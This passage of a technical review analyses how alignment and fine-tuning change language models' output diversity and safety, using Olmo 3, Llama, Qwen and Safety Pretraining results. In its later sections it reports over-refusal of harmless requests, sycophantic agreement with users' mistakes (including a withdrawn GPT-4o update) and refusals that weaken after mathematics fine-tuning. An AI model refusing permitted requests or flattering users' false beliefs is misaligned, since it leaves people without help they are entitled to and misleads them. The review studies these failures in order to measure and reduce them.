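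For Think, the same calculation gives 95% on IFEval and 65–71% on MBPP and the three mathematics tasks. The paper's text gives lower shares: 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The MBPP figure matters most because 38% would mean that removed errors explain most of the loss on that task, while the distances reported for both finished models imply that they explain less than half.

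HumanEval is the only task where removed errors clearly account for most of the lost diversity, but this result is also the least certain. The study puts the base model's accuracy on HumanEval at 1.6% in one analysis and 18% in another. In either case, its few correct programs come from a small part of the test. The calculation includes a prompt only if the model answered it correctly at least twice, so the base model's $D_c$ probably comes mostly from easy problems with one obvious solution. Its correct answers could therefore look less varied than they would across the whole test, which would understate the narrowing. However, a comparison of program structure supports the low figure for Instruct. Its correct HumanEval programs had an average structural distance of 0.593, compared with 0.590 for the base model. On MBPP, the distance fell from 0.927 for the base model to 0.693 for Instruct.

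A loss of diversity can be large as a share but small in absolute terms. On grade-school mathematics, the base model's correct solutions had a Vendi score of 1.7 and Think's had 1.3, so both models mostly solved each problem in one way. The score for correct answers fell more on IFEval, where any answer that meets the stated constraints is correct, from 3.2 to between 2.1 and 2.3.

The split can't be calculated for stories, summaries or questions of value, because no program can grade the outputs. These include the tasks where variety matters most. On PRISM, both finished models kept only 22% of the base model's embedding distance. The logical diversity score fell much less, from 1.09 to 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct, but this score can reflect inconsistency as well as different positions.

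### Whether the lost answers would have helped

Majority voting, in which a program samples a model several times and returns the most common answer, is one practical use of varied answers. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's score on grade-school mathematics from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the small gain to Think's nearly identical answers. Think also had little room to improve, because even with 16 attempts at each problem, no model in the study solved more than 97% of them.

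They also compared two models with equal accuracy, which is a fairer test. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning suppressed each solved about 49% of the problems. Voting raised accuracy by 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think, and RL-Zero's correct solutions were about twice as varied. But the variety of the wrong answers probably matters more. All correct solutions to an algebra problem end in the same result, so they count as votes for the same answer whatever their method. If a model is right 40% of the time, voting will usually pick the correct answer when the errors are scattered over ten different results, but not when half of the model's answers are the same wrong one.

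Another way to test whether useful answers disappeared is to count the problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

| Task | Base, one attempt / 16 | Think, one attempt / 16 | Instruct, one attempt / 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 50.0% / 75.6% | 76.8% / 78.8% | 70.8% / 81.2% |
| MBPP | 23.9% / 54.0% | 44.1% / 58.0% | 37.8% / 53.2% |
| HumanEval | 1.6% / 14.0% | 87.7% / 95.7% | 81.2% / 98.2% |
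| TruthfulQA | 10.0% / 28.5% | 8.6% / 19.3% | 8.1% / 19.6% |

On algebra and programming, post-training greatly improved accuracy on the first attempt, and at worst lowered the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts by less than one percentage point. Correct answers became less varied, but users who needed just one working solution lost almost nothing. Losses can appear with more attempts, as they did at 256 in the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier.

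The results differ on TruthfulQA, whose questions, such as what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds, invite common misconceptions. Post-training slightly lowered accuracy on the first attempt and reduced by about a third the share of questions that the model answered truthfully at least once. Voting lowered accuracy for the base model and Think, because the most common answer was often the misconception. All these scores are very low, so the automatic marking may have rejected many acceptable answers. If the pattern is right, post-training made the models' answers more repetitive but not more truthful.

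### Larger gaps and smaller ones

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions, sampling ten answers per question from each at a temperature of 1.0. It grouped answers into clusters if they shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. The base model's ten answers formed 9.26 clusters on average, and the aligned model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into a single cluster on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the aligned one.

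Much of this gap comes from limiting answers to 40 tokens. When Liu tried different limits on 50 of the questions, the aligned model produced 3.02 clusters at 40 tokens, 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200. A short answer to a factual question has room for little more than the main claim. Longer answers may only add different details to the same claim, but a comparison of letters would count them as different. So 3.58 is too low a measure of the aligned model's diversity at normal lengths, and 8.30 is probably too high. In the main experiment, the answers to 40% of the 790 questions formed a single cluster when Liu compared letters, and 79% when Liu compared embeddings.

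The effect also varies greatly between training recipes. On the same 200 questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 9.46 clusters as a base model and 9.31 after the full Tulu 3 recipe. But West and Potts found that models trained with this recipe were far more predictable than their base model at choosing random numbers, so a recipe that barely reduces variety on one task can remove a lot of it on another. Zephyr, which started from the base version of Mistral 7B, fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO. Liu blames DPO for the collapse because it produced most of the single-cluster questions, but SFT and DPO lowered the average number of clusters by almost the same amount.

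In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the loss token by token. Their measure was the branching factor, the effective number of ways to continue at each step. They took 50 samples per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, again at a temperature of 1.0. The branching factor was typically two to five times higher in base models than in aligned ones. The gap was largest at the start of an answer, where the factor could fall from 12 in a base model to 1.2 in an aligned one, so an aligned model often had little more than one likely way to begin.

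A few opening words may be enough to cause much of this narrowing. In one experiment, the base version of Llama 3 70B wrote answers, but a small aligned model supplied a single word whenever the base model gave no next token a high probability. Most of the supplied words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped. This suggests that the base model could already produce the narrow, assistant-like answers, and that alignment makes it produce them more reliably.

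Alignment causes only part of the decline in branching factor within an answer. The branching factor usually falls as any model writes, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply and then fell again, in both base and aligned models. Alignment lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early decline steeper.

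The diversity gap between base and aligned models depends heavily on temperature. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, Llama 3 70B had a branching factor of 1.31 as a base model and 1.28 after alignment. Many of the base model's extra branches led to wrong answers. At 0.6, with the least likely tokens excluded, the two models answered 78.0% and 78.5% of the questions correctly. At 1.0, with every token allowed, the aligned model still scored 75.9%, but the base model fell to 63.5%.

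The results by training stage are mixed, as they were for Olmo 3, and no stage causes most of the loss in every model. On a story-writing task, SFT lowered the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. For the 13B version, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. In another open training pipeline, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17.

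### Whether long answers gather what short ones said

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that quality control and aggregation explain most of the apparent loss of diversity. Quality control means that the aligned model stops giving irrelevant or unhelpful answers. Aggregation means that it combines in one long answer points that the base model would have spread over several samples. Dhingra described the same tendency to list several perspectives in one reply.

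One test compared Llama 2 7B with its aligned version, Llama 2 Chat, on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. Each model answered every question five times. On the controversial questions, average word overlap between answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36 with alignment, and the answers became about eleven times as long. Longer answers share more common words, which could explain part of the rise but not all of it, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers had an overlap of 0.45 and were only about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's.

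For the open-ended requests, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of it the aligned answer covered. Base-model answers with a lot of uncovered content tended to be unhelpful, and the aligned answer tended to cover most of what the helpful ones contained. On the controversial questions, GPT-4 classified each answer's position as yes, no, both or other. Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the aligned model's presented both.

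The shift from one-sided to two-sided answers is good evidence for aggregation. The evidence that nothing useful disappeared is weaker, because GPT-4 judged usefulness. It could rate a short, one-sided answer as unhelpful even if that answer expressed a position that the longer one covers only briefly. The base model was also weak by current standards, so alignment had more bad answers to remove.

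The Olmo 3 split supports Lake and colleagues on HumanEval, where removed errors account for about 90% of the diversity loss in Instruct. Removed errors explain only about 30–40% of the loss on mathematics and MBPP, and less than 10% on IFEval. Aggregation, the combining of several answers into one, can't explain much of the rest, because a program usually implements one approach, a solution to an algebra problem rarely works through several methods, and a short story doesn't contain the plots of several others. Aggregation remains a plausible explanation for PRISM, where an answer can describe several positions, but the embedding scores don't show whether Olmo 3's answers do.

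### Counting only good answers

Shypula and colleagues got a different ranking of models when they combined diversity with quality. They gave models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families 108 open-ended programming prompts. Each prompt described a kind of input and let the model decide what the program should do with it. The models wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. A second test used 100 creative-writing prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity.

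The table shows effect sizes, which are differences between averages, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the second kind of model scored higher, and values above 0.8 or below −0.8 count as large.

| Comparison | Programs, embeddings alone | Programs, with validity | Stories, similarity alone | Stories, with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base and SFT | −0.42 | 1.36 | −2.61 | 1.66 |
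| Base and reinforcement learning | −2.12 | 1.54 | −5.68 | 3.91 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | −2.29 | 2.49 | −4.67 | 2.76 |

When quality was ignored, the base models' outputs were the most varied and those of models trained with reinforcement learning were the least. The order reversed when the measure included quality, which gives "effective diversity". The evidence for DPO was weaker, because it gave more effective diversity than SFT on stories, but the difference on programs was too small to distinguish from chance.

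This reversal occurred because models trained with reinforcement learning produced many more valid programs than SFT models. When Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs, those from the reinforcement learning models repeated the same behaviour much more often, with an effect size of −3.12.

Part of the reversal on stories comes from the formula, which multiplies the difference between two texts by the quality scores of both. Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.5 and an average difference of 0.6, while an aligned model's have a quality of 0.9 and a difference of 0.3. The base model scores $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.15$. The aligned model scores higher, at $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 \approx 0.24$, even though its stories differ half as much.

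This measure and the Olmo 3 split treat failed prompts differently. If a model produces no valid program for a prompt, Shypula and colleagues score its diversity on that prompt as zero, while Karouzos and colleagues leave the prompt out of $D_c$. A base model that fails on most prompts but writes varied programs for the rest will therefore score low on the first measure and high on the second. The first measure is the better guide for someone who wants usable ideas from a fixed number of samples, and it favours aligned models. Variety among good answers should matter more to someone who can easily filter out failures and take more samples, and the base model clearly had more of it on five of the six Olmo 3 tasks.

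### Colours, animals and politicians

Some tasks have no correct answer and allow only one view per reply. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used two such tasks from psychology. In one, a model named the colour it associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". In the other, it chose which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third.

The team wanted to know whether a model could imitate a population of different people. They created simulated individuals by raising the temperature or by giving the model descriptions with a race, gender, age, home town and occupation. In the colour task, 150 simulated individuals answered twice for each of 199 words. The score for a word is

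$$d_w = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{\left|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s)-\Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\right|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $S$ is the set of individuals, $\Delta E_{\text{internal}}$ is the perceived difference between one individual's two colours, and $\Delta E_{\text{population}}$ is the typical difference between the colours of different individuals. People tend to agree more with themselves than with others, which gives them an average score of 15.82. A model that draws every answer from the same range of colours may look varied, but its simulated individuals differ from themselves about as much as from each other, so its score should be lower. Chance differences raise the score because the formula ignores their sign, so even a completely uniform population would not score zero.

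No model matched human diversity on these tasks, and the aligned models were generally less diverse than the versions they were paired with. Errors can't easily explain the lower diversity, since no colour is wrong for "obligation" and the team discarded answers that contained no valid colour. Aggregation can't explain it either, because each reply gives only one colour or one choice. The Olmo 3 split can't measure this kind of loss, and Lake and colleagues did not test it.

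However, only one of the five pairs compares an aligned model with a true base model, Llama 2 7B. The "non-aligned" model in the other four had already gone through instruction tuning, so those pairs show what preference training adds to instruction tuning. All ten models had 7B parameters. The study is good evidence that preference training can make a simulated population more uniform, but it provides little evidence of how much of the base model's variety had already disappeared before that training. The loss of variety matters mainly to people who want a model to stand in for many different respondents, and a user asking for advice might never notice it.

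### Sameness among deployed models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the source of the time metaphors discussed earlier, reported that individual models repeated themselves and that models from different developers gave similar answers. The similarity between models limits how much variety a user can gain by switching chatbots. It looked smaller against Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter baseline, but did not disappear.

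That study does not show how much of the similarity between models comes from alignment. Developers train on many of the same web pages, and some train on the output of other companies' models. Both teacher models for Olmo 3 Think came from other developers, and the data for Olmo 3 Instruct included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Such training could make models from different developers more alike even if each model's own outputs stayed varied.

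Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, compared models with a search engine instead. They asked 27 models about 155 topics and measured the variety of the factual claims in the answers. Nearly all the models produced less varied claims than a basic web search, although newer models tended to do better than older ones. Because the study counted claims rather than comparing whole answers, a long answer that gathered many different points would have received credit for them, but most models still didn't match the range of information found through web search.

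Karouzos and colleagues cite the diversity gap between 27 language models and web search as a consequence of diversity collapse in post-training. The comparison can't establish that, because search results come from many authors and a single model might be less diverse even before alignment. Testing the base versions of the same models on the same topics, and counting only their accurate claims, would show how much of the gap alignment causes.

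## How far alignment reduces unacceptable outputs, and which failures remain

Alignment usually makes unacceptable outputs much rarer, but the reduction varies between models, languages and tests. The same training can also cause new failures, such as refusing harmless requests or agreeing with a user's mistake.

### How the training lowers the rate

The most direct way to reduce unacceptable outputs is to include refusals among the example answers in SFT. Training then raises the probability of a refusal after a harmful request, which leaves less probability for other continuations. Refusals alone can teach a model to decline anything that looks harmful, so developers also add harmless requests with helpful answers. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests for this purpose. They replaced the words that made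 a request harmful with a placeholder, then filled it with either harmful or harmless terms. An invented example is the pair "How do I get into my neighbour's flat without a key?" and "How do I get into my own flat without a key?" Their training mix gave a weight of 10.5% to harmful requests with refusals, 16% to harmless requests with answers and 73.5% to general instruction data.

Preference training gives harmless answers a higher reward than harmful ones. By the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, a large gap between the two rewards makes the harmful answer very rare, though never impossible. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that reward models learn from very little feedback compared with the range of possible texts, so they can score inputs wrongly when these are unlike their training data. A harmful answer in an unfamiliar form may then keep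 most of its probability.

A model can generate both kinds of data from written rules, as in Constitutional AI. Rules can also guide the writing of pretraining text. In *Safety Pretraining*, a model turned harmful web pages into dialogues, and the rules required the assistant in them to decline clearly, explain why without judging the user, and offer an alternative where one existed.

### Base and aligned versions of the same model

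Early comparisons showed that alignment reduced toxic outputs, though some gains depended on the prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues told GPT-3 and InstructGPT to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. The advantage disappeared without that instruction. When they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's, because training to follow instructions had also made it better at following bad ones. Meta reported a larger reduction for Llama 2 in 2023. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic statements about minority groups, the share of toxic outputs fell from about a quarter for the 70B base model to almost zero for the chat version.

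Neuwinger and colleagues recently compared base models with their aligned versions across five families of open models. In the table, each cell with two numbers gives the base model's rate and then the aligned model's, in per cent. The first two tests cover several languages. OR-Bench and XSTest measure over-refusal.

| Family | Compliance with harmful requests | Toxic text | Refusals on OR-Bench | Refusals on XSTest, aligned only |
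|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 19.8 / 0.8 | 48.2 / 4.4 | 2.1 / 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Apertus | 12.2 / 0.7 | 45.9 / 4.7 | 2.1 / 82.6 | 8.0 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.7 / 2.1 | 45.9 / 7.0 | 3.0 / 52.5 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.5 / 0.3 | 45.7 / 3.8 | 27.9 / 79.8 | 2.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 7.9 / 7.8 | 3.6 / 83.2 | 4.0 |

In four of the five families, toxicity fell by 85–92% after alignment. The exception is the newer version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, whose base version was already about as low in toxicity as the aligned Olmo 3. That base model also refused 29.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, which suggests that its training data contained many refusals. It is probably another "base" model trained on a good deal of assistant-style text.

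The compliance column is harder to interpret, because a base model can fail to comply by writing something irrelevant. On XSTest, for example, the Llama 3.1 base model's rates of complying with unsafe requests and refusing safe ones were both 0%, but fewer than half of its replies were clear enough to score. Some of the low compliance rates for base models may therefore reflect incoherence, in which case the table understates what alignment achieved.

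More than one stage of training contributed to the improvement. For the first Apertus model, the developer's SFT lowered compliance from 12.2% to 1.7%, and later training lowered it to 0.7%. For Olmo 3, SFT cut toxicity from 45.9% to 13.3% but left compliance at 6.8%, slightly above the base model. Later stages reduced compliance to 2.1%.

### One design before and after safety tuning

*Safety Pretraining* examined a single 1.7-billion-parameter design at three points in its training. The team scored web text for risk from 0 to 5. They had a model rewrite passages scored 1 to 3 to explain the risks, and turn passages scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues and articles on ethics. They also inserted a warning token at random positions in harmful passages. This token makes possible SafeBeam, a sampling method that keeps several candidate continuations and, at each step, discards the half most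 likely to be followed by the token.

All versions then went through nearly the same instruction and safety tuning. Finally, the team fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of harmless grade-school math problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful prompts.

| Pretraining | Base model | After safety tuning | After mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
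| Safety data | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety data, with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The fall from 44% to 11% given earlier for this study therefore came from the data and SafeBeam together. The data alone lowered the rate to 28.8%.

The first two columns use different tests. The base models received the openings of harmful texts and the tuned models received requests, so the drop from 44.1% to 1.6% does not measure safety tuning alone. The last two columns use the same four sets of requests and can be compared directly. For the ordinary model, a short round of mathematics training multiplied the rate by 24. (In the paper's text, this increase appears as "nearly quadrupling", which doesn't match its chart.) Medical and legal fine-tuning can weaken safety too.

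Safety data in pretraining helped, but less than the paper suggests. The paper says the safety-pretrained models showed only a marginal increase in unacceptable outputs after fine-tuning, but without SafeBeam, which filters the model's continuations during generation, the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. This final rate was about 40% lower than the ordinary model's, but still far too high for a public chatbot. Much of the remaining protection came from SafeBeam.

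Just after safety tuning, all three versions looked almost equally safe, so testing only at that point would not have revealed how differently they would behave later.

### Whether alignment removes a tendency or covers it

*Safety Pretraining* concludes that "alignment is not unlearning". Mathematics problems contain no instructions for causing harm, so fine-tuning on them could not have taught the model to write harmful answers, and it must have kept that ability throughout safety tuning. This argument is convincing about the ability, but it is weaker evidence that harmful web text left a tendency that safety tuning merely hid. Fine-tuning on data where every request gets an answer could also have weakened the model's habit of refusing.

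Another experiment in the same paper favours the second explanation. The team varied the pretraining data, applied the same safety tuning and mathematics fine-tuning, and measured compliance again, this time without SafeBeam:

| Pretraining data | Compliance after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
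| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same plus articles on ethics | 23.0% |

The model pretrained on only the safest text had the highest failure rate, though it should have had the lowest if the failures came from harmful text resurfacing. One reason clean data isn't enough, according to *Beyond Safe Data*, is that a model can combine harmless knowledge and skills into unsafe behaviour. For example, a model trained on household chemistry and able to write clear instructions has most of what is required to answer a dangerous question on the subject. The safest text also gave the model fewer examples of how to treat such a question.

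Alignment seems to teach a model to refuse without removing its general ability to answer, and later training can weaken the refusal while leaving that ability in place. Earlier work cited in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects of alignment are often limited to the first few tokens of a response. This would fit the low branching factor that Yang and colleagues measured at the start of aligned models' answers. If the refusal depends mostly on how an answer begins, training on answers that begin differently could easily disturb it.

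The gap between 43.8% and 38.8% is small enough that repeating the training might shrink or reverse it. Sam and colleagues, several of whom were on the first team, trained four more 1.7B models on 600 billion tokens each. The models saw only safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of training, and then the mixture with rewritten harmful text and refusals. With ordinary sampling, the base models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that never switched was the least safe. This supports carefully teaching a model about harmful topics. The experiment doesn't retest whether the safest text is worse than ordinary web text, because none of the four models trained on ordinary web text. An earlier switch also means more safety data in total, which may explain part of the timing result. It can't explain all of it, because the model with the most safety data wasn't the safest.

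Differences from pretraining can also last through alignment training without later fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared an unmodified model with one given extra pretraining text about well-behaved AI systems, using the same post-training for both. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model given the extra text gave misaligned answers 9% of the time and the unmodified one 34%. Surprisingly, a model given extra text about badly behaved AI was also less misaligned than the unmodified one. This resembles Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment, which made a base model's toxicity easier to suppress. The pattern isn't reliable, though, because other ways of adding such text raised misalignment that post-training didn't undo.

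Two models can refuse harmful requests at similar rates after SFT and then diverge. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one with safety data in the last part of pretraining and one with ordinary web text. After SFT, the version with safety data refused slightly fewer harmful requests. Both then went through the same DPO, which reduced their refusals, but the version with safety data lost fewer and ended with the higher refusal rate. The refusal rate after SFT had not shown this advantage, much as in *Safety Pretraining*.

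### Over-refusal

A model that can't perfectly tell harmful requests from harmless ones will make some errors, and the rewards used in training determine which kind. Suppose the model loses nine points for a harmful answer and one point for a needless refusal. If a request has a 15% chance of being harmful, answering loses 1.35 points on average and refusing loses 0.85. The best policy is to refuse every request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, even though most requests just above that threshold are harmless. Over-refusal can therefore be the behavior that training rewards most.

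In the comparison by Neuwinger and colleagues, the refusal rate on OR-Bench rose above 50% in four of the five families, but the same aligned models refused only 3–8% of the safe requests in XSTest. The team's judge model classed about 20% of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless prompts as harmful. If the judge is right, a perfect model would refuse about 20% of the prompts, and Llama 3.1, which refused 4.6%, must have answered more than three quarters of the harmful ones. Its refusal rate, the lowest on OR-Bench, would then partly reflect a safety failure. But mislabelled prompts can't explain refusal rates of 80%, so OR-Bench does seem to expose a sensitivity to certain kinds of wording that XSTest misses.

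The team's own matched pairs allow a closer comparison, because the harmful and harmless requests share most of their words. On one set, in 60 languages, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B complied with 0.4% of the translated harmful requests and refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. Qwen3.5-27B also complied with 0.4%, but refused only 3.5%. So, at least on this set, a model could refuse far fewer harmless requests without complying with more harmful ones. On a second set, Qwen refused 17.0% of the harmless requests and GPT-OSS refused 45.1%. Safety experts who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so all four refusal rates are probably too high.

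The evidence on over-refusal in *Safety Pretraining* is less clear. The safety-pretrained model seemed no less helpful than the ordinary one on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics, although the paper's introduction mentions modest drawbacks. In the follow-up by Sam and colleagues, models given the safety data earlier refused somewhat more harmless requests when SafeBeam was on.

Needless refusals also reduce useful diversity. If a user asks how to kill a Python process and the model refuses ten times in different words, the user has no solutions to choose from.

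### Weaker protection in other languages

Most safety data is in English, and refusals learned in English do not always carry over to other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues gave the aligned 7B Olmo 3 model the same harmful requests in many languages. It complied with 1.3% of them in English, 35.0% in Slovak and 38.6% in Korean, and the average across all languages was 21.5%. The model is competent enough in these languages to be useful, but its reward model or refusal examples evidently covered them poorly.

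The gap isn't universal, since Llama 3.3 70B complied with 13.0% of the original English requests and 5.3% of the translated ones. Some of the smaller differences may come from the choice of judge model. Two other judges agreed with the main one on 71% and 74% of a sample of answers to harmful requests, and using one of them reversed the gap between English and other languages for the 8B Apertus model. Olmo's gap is much larger than that model's, but the check did not include Olmo.

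Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages reduced Olmo's average rate of compliance with harmful requests to 4.3%, and DPO reduced it further to 2.9%. Compliance fell even in languages missing from the new data. But the refusal rate for harmless non-English requests rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after SFT and was still 19.8% after DPO.

### Agreement with the user's mistakes

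Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a view because the user holds it, even if it is false. It can arise from the same preference training that reduces toxicity, since people sometimes prefer answers that confirm their beliefs. The output is unacceptable when the model agrees with a dangerous belief.

Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure colds and asks how many to take. The starting model corrects the user 80% of the time and agrees 20% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, perhaps because they share the misconception, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that answer a higher reward. At the optimum for $\beta=5$, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of $(0.6/0.4)^5\approx7.6$, and the model agrees 65% of the time. Alignment has more than tripled the rate of a harmful answer. The KL penalty limits this increase but can't correct a reward that favors the harmful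 answer.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, meaning flattering and too agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. How often preference training has this effect depends on the raters and the topic. Raters who check facts would reward the model for correcting a user's mistake, so the same training would make sycophancy rarer.

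### One wrong answer, repeated with confidence

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but that the match was much worse after post-training.

Sharpening the distribution can cause this. Suppose that on a certain kind of question a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and that the first is right in 60% of cases. The exponent of 3.85 from the earlier example of typicality bias would raise the first answer's probability from 60% to 83%, but that answer would still be right in only 60% of cases.

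Liu cites research in which instruction tuning made the confidence that models express in words more accurate. A model's "I'm fairly sure" may therefore be informative even when its token probabilities are poorly calibrated.

Repetition also disables a common method of catching errors, which is to sample several answers and treat disagreement as a warning. A score called AUROC measures how often a warning signal is stronger for a wrong answer than for a right one, with 0.5 meaning chance. In Liu's main test, the sampled answers formed a single cluster on 40% of TruthfulQA questions. Disagreement necessarily scored 0.5 on those questions, because there was none whether the answer was right or wrong. Raising the temperature to 1.5 only reduced their share to 38%. A user who sees ten matching answers may take them as confirmation, even though all ten could repeat the same misconception. Majority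 voting on TruthfulQA had the same problem in the Olmo 3 experiments.

Alignment made the answers alike, but the token probabilities still reflect some of the model's uncertainty. On the same single-cluster questions, token entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.603, which is weak but better than disagreement between answers. On grade-school mathematics, the AUROC was 0.724, and answering only the half of the questions with the lowest uncertainty raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. A developer with access to the probabilities can therefore detect some errors that a user who compares answers can't.

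### Alignment training that fails

Alignment training sometimes has almost no effect on safety. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop earlier versions of a small Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. One attempt used about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers from an outside dataset. The report warns that DPO can look perfect by its own training measures and still leave behaviour unchanged, especially when the existing habit is strong and the dataset is small.

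The DPO loss allows this because it compares only the two answers in each pair. Suppose the model gives one harmful answer 90% of the time, and the chosen and rejected answers in the data each have a probability of one in a million. DPO can make the chosen answer a hundred times as likely as the rejected one, which lowers the loss, while the model still gives that harmful answer about 90% of the time. Neuwinger and colleagues sampled the pairs from the model they were training, so the rejected answers were ones it actually gave. In most of their experiments, DPO then lowered compliance further.

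Large developers with far more data can fail as well. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for its flattery had generally looked good in the company's tests before release. OpenAI later said that none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. A test that counts toxic sentences or refusals might not reveal sycophancy.

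## What domain fine-tuning does to diversity

Domain fine-tuning narrows a model on purpose. A model trained on court judgments should write about law in a lawyer's style, and it is fine if it gets worse at poetry. But a lawyer would object if the model used to suggest four different grounds for an appeal and now suggests the same one every time. Only this second change reduces the diversity of responses to a single prompt.

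The narrower style is easy to detect. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned on questions about AI software used 2.36 specialist terms per answer, compared with 1.58 in the reference answers. Its answers were also longer, which may explain part of the difference. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging diversity by whether a user would see two answers as meaningfully different for the task. A narrower style does not in itself make a model less diverse by that measure, because ten answers full of legal jargon can still contain ten different arguments.

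### The best solution copies the data

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining and, unlike preference training, has no reward that favors some good answers over others. The model that minimizes this loss therefore reproduces the frequencies in its training data.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* turns this into a bound. It measures diversity by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

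$$C(p)=\sum_y p(y)^2$$

For answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, that is 0.46. If $p$ is the distribution in the data and $q$ the model's, then

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

When the KL divergence between the data and the model is 0.01, their collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. As training brings the divergence towards zero, the model's diversity must approach that of the data, whether it started lower or higher.

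The theorem gives a useful bound for a one-letter answer but almost no information about a page of medical advice, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. If a 200-token answer has a divergence of 0.01 at each token, the total is 2 and the bound is 1.41. That bound rules nothing out, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

### When the data shows one of four good answers

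Suppose a patient asks, "How can I remember to take my tablets?" Four answers are equally good: setting a phone alarm, using a weekly pill box, taking them with breakfast, and asking a partner for a reminder. Before fine-tuning, the model gives each a probability of 25%, but the training set contains the question once, with the phone alarm as its answer.

The model can now lower the loss only by taking probability away from the other three answers. In a toy model where each answer has its own score, every update (with a step size of one) raises the alarm's score by one minus its probability and lowers each other score by that answer's probability:

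| Passes over the example | Phone alarm | Each other answer | Loss | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 48% | 17% | 0.74 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 8% | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 92% | 3% | 0.08 | 1.4 |

If the data had shown all four answers equally often, the updates would have cancelled out and each answer would have stayed at 25%. A real network shares its parameters between prompts, so the other answers may keep some of their probability if they appear with similar questions in the data.

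The study breaks the expected result of training on limited data into parts. Let $R$ be the model's collision probability divided by the target's, so that $R=2$ means the model offers half as many effective choices as it should. Averaged over many training runs,

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\text{variance}+\|b\|^2+2\,p\cdot b\Big]$$

Here $b$ is the difference between the average model and the target, and the variance measures how much the models from separate runs differ. If each run's dataset contains one of the four tablet answers, chosen at random, and each model memorises the answer in its dataset, the models average out to 25% per answer, so $b$ is zero. But each model always repeats its one answer, so $R$ is 4, and the variance term accounts for all of the excess.

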